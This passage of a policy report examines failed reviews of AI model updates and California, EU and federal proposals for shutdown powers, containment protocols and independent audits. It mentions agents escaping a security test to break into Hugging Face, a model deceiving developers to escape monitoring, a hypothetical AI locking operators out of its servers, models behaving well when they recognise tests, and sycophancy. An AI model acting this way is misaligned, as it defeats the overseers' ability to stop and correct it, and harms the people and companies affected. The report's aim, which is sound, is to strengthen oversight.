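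The faults also differ in what could have prevented them. Software that refuses unapproved edits could have stopped the February and May changes to Grok, but it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI had reviewed and approved. A test for sycophancy, or a rule that gave testers' doubts more weight, could have stopped that update. Longer test sessions might have exposed the bug in Claude Code.

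These cases can't show how often review fails, because companies rarely publish accounts of faults that their reviewers caught and can't explain faults that nobody noticed. The accounts also come from the companies at fault, which have reasons to present each failure as limited and fixed.

### What the companies promised, and what they did

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. It was also adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to test some updates early with volunteers. It said it would announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations.

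Outsiders can't easily check whether testers' doubts now block launches, because OpenAI makes those decisions internally. The goblin investigation is some evidence that OpenAI has become better at tracing strange behaviour to its cause, and OpenAI says the work produced new tools for auditing models. But finding the cause took several months and more than one model release.

OpenAI's first statement after the rollback also said that users would be able to choose from several default personalities. The company later introduced this choice, and one of the options was the Nerdy style that spread mentions of goblins. This remedy was itself a change to training, and it passed review despite having a fault.

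xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's system prompts, add checks so that employees could not edit them without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. It did publish prompts, but the line about political correctness that it blamed in July was missing from the published history. Willison concluded that updating the public copy by hand was inadequate and recommended publishing each new prompt automatically. A public prompt helps outsiders to find faults only if it matches the one in use.

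Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that by November 2025 xAI was regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. Anthropic published some of its prompts, but not the descriptions of the model's tools. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. xAI therefore kept the promise that outsiders can check most easily, but the published prompts give little evidence of whether employees can still bypass review.

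Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep measuring the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the assistant less capable would get a longer trial period and a gradual release. More Anthropic staff would use the public version, which could have helped catch the bug that internal experiments hid. The company was also giving its AI reviewer access to more repositories.

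Customers could see some corrections at once. Anthropic raised the default effort again, removed the word limit and reset subscribers' usage limits on April 23. But the promised tests and trial periods are internal, so customers have to take the company's word for them or watch for further regressions.

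## What do laws and outside auditors require?

Few laws yet make AI companies prove that their safeguards work. As of December 2026, no US statute requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to keep a working way to shut those models down. The first state-mandated annual audits of these developers begin in 2028. Legislators have proposed much more since the summer of 2026, when AI agents broke into other companies' computers during tests.

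| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies from December 2027 at the earliest | People must be able to override and stop high-risk systems |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, takes effect at the start of 2027 | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
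| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026, not yet in operation | State certification of safety reviewers, and a register of AI auditors |
| Federal AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in July 2026, not passed | Shutdown capability, and federal power to order its use |
| California's *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* | Recommendations to legislators | Tested containment plans, and state power to order a shutdown |
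| California AB 1 and SB 27 | Introduced on December 7, 2026 | State emergency orders, and evaluators chosen by the state |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Shutdown capability and annual audits |

### Duties already in force

California's rules matter beyond the state because so many developers are there. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies in the state. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect how California applies SB 53 to affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad.

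SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify an old one. These documents cover the use of outside assessors, but the law does not require companies to hire any. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators dropped a planned requirement for independent audits, due to start in 2030, to answer opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that new legislation may then be needed.

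Companies must report most critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model counts as an incident if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can also count. But an agent's hack of another company may fall outside the definition if it injures nobody.

That gap became important in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The September executive order directed officials to study a wider definition that would cover such incidents. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation that the company misled and endangered the public by failing to set up proper safeguards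 and monitoring. A lawsuit can punish a company for weak controls after harm occurs, but companies still lack a clear standard to meet beforehand.

### The European Union's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps control a medical device. The people overseeing such a system must be able to ignore or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

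None of this applies yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Whether Article 14 covers a system depends on what the system is for, so a chatbot is not covered merely because it is powerful. Under other parts of the Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, ask for access to its source code, and require the company to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. By the Act's timetable, the Commission has had these powers since August 2, 2026. They are the closest thing to a shutdown power in the laws described here, but they suit a slow investigation better than stopping an agent that is already doing damage.

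### From SB 1047 to the AI Kill Switch Act

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning halting a model's training and every copy under the developer's control. The bill would also have required annual audits by an outside firm from January 2026, two years before the Illinois audits start. Each developer would have had to keep the full audit report for as long as the model was available plus five years, and show it to the attorney general on request.

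Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. Two years later, he revived the idea of a kill switch in his executive order, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026).

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model trained with more than $100 million worth of computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*. These companies would have to maintain the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models.

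The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in an emergency. According to PolicyRisk, a site that analyses bills, an order could require the company to stop running the model, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. The company would have to preserve the model weights and its records of the model's activity, and tell affected users when practicable. Investigators would need the weights to find the cause of the emergency, and the company would need them to restore the service after a mistaken order.

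Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports fines of up to $2 million a day for lacking the required capability and up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order. The larger fine would deter small companies much more than the largest ones. For a company at the revenue threshold, 25 days at $20 million would equal a year's qualifying revenue. A hypothetical company with $36.5 billion in annual revenue takes in $100 million a day, so ignoring the order would take only a fifth of its revenue.

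The bill had not passed by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wanted Congress to pass it before newly elected members take their seats on January 3. If it doesn't pass by then, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's Risk Containment Protocol

Newsom's order gave officials until November 16 to advise on a kill switch for frontier models, and they worked with four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, replaces the single switch with a Risk Containment Protocol. Each large developer would prepare ways to intervene at several levels. A protocol might begin by cancelling one agent's credentials and end by taking the whole model offline.

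A narrower stop is a better design than one switch for the whole model because it lets staff act earlier, on weaker evidence. They may hesitate to use a switch that cuts off millions of customers.

A licensed auditor would test the protocol, and a senior company official would certify it. US law already requires chief executives to certify the financial reports of listed companies, which gives them a personal reason to check the figures. The testing matters more than the certification because it could reveal a gap like Knight Capital's lack of clear guidance on when to disconnect its order router.

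To test whether an agent can be stopped, an auditor could let it start several helpers and scheduled jobs on an isolated copy of the system, order a stop, and time how long everything takes to end. The model might recognise the test and behave well, so the auditor should also check that each stop mechanism works without the model's cooperation.

The state would be able to order a shutdown itself if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The order would take effect at once, and a court would review it afterwards. The report also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting most safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Faster reporting may do as much for containment as the shutdown power, since officials can't order a shutdown until they know a system is out of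 control.

Legislators have begun to turn these recommendations into bills. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on December 7. Under the bill, California's Office of Emergency Services could suspend a model's training, use or release. SB 27, from State Senator Josh Becker, would let the same office limit the computing power that companies use for frontier AI research and delay the internal use of models that automate that research.

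Federal law could block both. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Nobody had formally introduced it when California's session opened. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, supports the state's plan and has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### Who may order a shutdown, and on what evidence?

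The US government has already taken frontier models offline without a shutdown law. In June 2026, it used the Commerce Department's export controls to issue an order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone. According to an Anthropic statement quoted by Roll Call, the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

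Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an article in which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein criticised the episode. He argues that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when, and by what standard, to use it. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier make a similar complaint about the new proposals in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026). They argue that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would turn off, and when it would be justified.

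The Kill Switch Act answers the first of these questions. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) names the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. All three serve the president, so consulting each other is a weak check on a politically motivated order. A state power would add a second authority, and its orders would also affect people outside the state. For example, if California suspended a model's training, nobody anywhere would get the finished model.

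It is less clear which models an order would turn off. Tom's Hardware describes the federal power as covering deployed models that cause catastrophic harm. But in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI was running an internal test, and one of the models was unreleased. If "deployed" excludes such tests, the bill would not cover the kind of incident its sponsors cite. AB 1 avoids this problem by covering training and internal use as well as release.

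The hardest question is what evidence an order requires. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the bill defines a "loss-of-control scenario" as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. Read literally, this could include the Replit agent's deletion of a customer's database. The practical standard will depend on detailed rules about which companies, models and incidents count, which the bill leaves to the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and which don't exist yet.

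Supporters reply that the greater danger is having no reliable way to stop a system. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that no law guarantees companies can shut down a model that escapes human control. Lieu argued that the government needs a "clear authority and process". That is a stronger answer to Rozenshtein than it may appear, because the June order showed that officials can already force a shutdown by other means. A statute with a real standard of evidence could limit officials' power as well as add to it.

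It could also provide an appeal. According to PolicyRisk, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, the Secretary would have five days to decide, and the company would have 60 days to go to court. The first appeal would therefore go to the official who gave the order, and could take a week. The speed of an independent review affects how much evidence an order should need.

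In an invented example, a shutdown costs users and the company $100 million a day, and prevents $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The order is worth giving if the probability of danger is above this break-even point:

break-even probability = days the order lasts × $100 million / $10 billion

| How long a mistaken order stands | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 1% |
| 7 days | 7% |
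| 60 days | 60% |

Officials can reasonably act on slight evidence if a judge will review the order the next day, but they should be fairly sure if the order will stand for two months. This supports California's plan to let orders take effect before court review, but only if the court then acts quickly. Waiting for review is risky because an agent can do its damage while lawyers are still filing papers. The example leaves out harm that money can't repair, including harm from the shutdown itself.

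Other critics doubt the switch itself. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario in which a rogue AI system has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The article treats such scenarios as science fiction, but they are a fair test of any proposal, and a switch that relied on those passwords would fail it. Operators would need another way to stop the system, such as cutting off the computers, and would have to protect it from both the system and attackers. An attacker who captured the switch for a widely used model could disable every service built on it.

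### Who audits AI companies?

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028.

California has begun by regulating the auditors. SB 813 sets up state certification for independent verification organisations, which review AI models and systems for safety risks and recommend improvements. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. Newsom's order requires officials to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and sets a December 1, 2027 deadline for implementing AB 1405.

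The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) analyses an early version of SB 813, a bill that later changed substantially. That version offered companies immunity from civil claims if a private body certified their model, which would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

California companies do not yet have to use these organisations. The executive order raised the question of whether the state should require large developers to host them on site for periodic audits and have them verify the developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments. The November report recommends mandatory oversight. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

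### Four levels of assurance

Audits can differ greatly in depth, and a certificate does not show how much the auditor saw. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit should give outsiders. It defines a frontier AI audit as one in which outsiders use deep, secure access to non-public information to rigorously check a developer's safety and security claims, as well as its systems and practices.

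At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. They have limited access and depend heavily on what the company gives them, as in most outside tests that companies arrange today. At level 2, they see more internal information and examine how the organisation works, so they rely less on its statements. Level 3 requires enough access to detect serious deception by the company. Level 4 requires continuous verification that could withstand determined deception and support a treaty between countries that do not trust each other. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the starting point for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

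After the developer repairs the chatbot that recommended an unsafe dose of a medicine, auditors with limited access could ask it thousands of questions about doses. With more access, they could also read the new training examples, check who approved them, and interview the staff who tested the repair. To rule out deception, they would have to confirm for themselves that the chatbot customers use has the same weights as the one they examined.

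### Do audits reach individual changes?

None of the laws in force routinely requires an outsider to check a change before its release. SB 53 mainly requires documents about policies and test results. Its release reports cover substantial modifications, but a new line in a system prompt or a small edit to the harness would probably not count. The EU's rules for high-risk systems require a new assessment after a substantial modification, but for many systems the company does the assessment itself. The European Commission may ask for source code only when it investigates a model.

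AB 1 would go further by requiring developers to assess severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it, with oversight from evaluators chosen by the state. But this requirement would apply to models, while most of the faulty updates to Grok and Claude Code were changes to prompts, settings or ordinary code.

Annual audits are also slow compared with the changes they are meant to check. The bug that made Claude Code forgetful was live for 15 days. If such a bug is equally likely to start on any day of the year, a four-week audit has about a 12% chance of overlapping with it ((28 + 15) / 365). Anthropic also moved from Claude Mythos 5 to 5.1 and then to 5.2 between June and November 2026, so an audit of one version may describe a model that customers no longer use.

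Auditors also cannot read every change afterwards. The invented company makes 500 changes a week, or 26,000 a year. If auditors checked a random sample of 260 and found no faults, the 3/n rule implies that about 300 of the year's changes could still be faulty.

Auditors can learn more by testing the company's controls. They can use software to search the records of all 26,000 changes for missing approvals. They can also try to merge a harmless change without approval and see whether the system refuses it. At xAI, this test might have exposed the weakness that let two people alter Grok's prompt without review. It would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reviewed and approved. To catch that kind of fault, auditors have to examine how the company decides what to release, including what it does when testers have doubts but the figures look good.

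### Auditors who depend on their clients

Auditors who need an AI company's permission to work have a reason to be lenient, even if the company doesn't pay them, because it can decline to work with a critical auditor again. Rif Saurous of the evaluation group METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to Lost Coast Outpost.

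The November report recommends that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors, so that companies could no longer choose their own. Companies would still pay fees, but an auditor would gain little by pleasing them. The state could also revoke the licence of an auditor that lacked independence or technical skill. Both measures would give the state more power, and it would need enough expertise to tell a careful audit from a superficial one.

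Independent auditors can do little without enough access and time, as Apollo Research's short test of GPT-6 Astra showed. Auditors placed inside the companies, as the executive order suggested, could watch staff make decisions, but they might also become friendly with the people they assess. Rotating the auditors regularly would reduce that risk, though each new team would need time to learn the company's systems.

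Whistleblowers can report what a company does not show its auditors. SB 53 already protects some employees who raise safety concerns, and the November report proposes extending that protection to contractors and former employees.

### What companies disclose about containment

Companies have published more about how they test models than about how they would contain one that escaped their control. Cobo's *OpenAI Backs California AI Safety Bill It Previously Opposed* (2026) reports a comparison of five major developers by Guidelight AI Standards. OpenAI scored highest on plans for containing rogue models, and Anthropic and Meta scored lowest. Cobo, which offers a digital wallet for AI agents, is only a second-hand source for this ranking. Published plans are also weak evidence of readiness, because staff may never have practised them and some companies may keep good procedures private.

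General safety ratings are no substitute for assessing containment planning directly. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, ranking it first in five of six areas. So a company can lead on transparency, research and governance and still rank near the bottom on containment planning.

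The Hugging Face attack happened even though OpenAI was at the top of Guidelight's list. In August the company called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. It promised stronger protections for training and evaluation. It also dropped its opposition to SB 53 and asked California to strengthen the law with monitoring during both stages.

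Outsiders would learn more from the results of shutdown drills than from plans or promises. A company could publish how long it took to stop a group of agents, which of their scheduled jobs kept running, and who had the authority to order a shutdown overnight.
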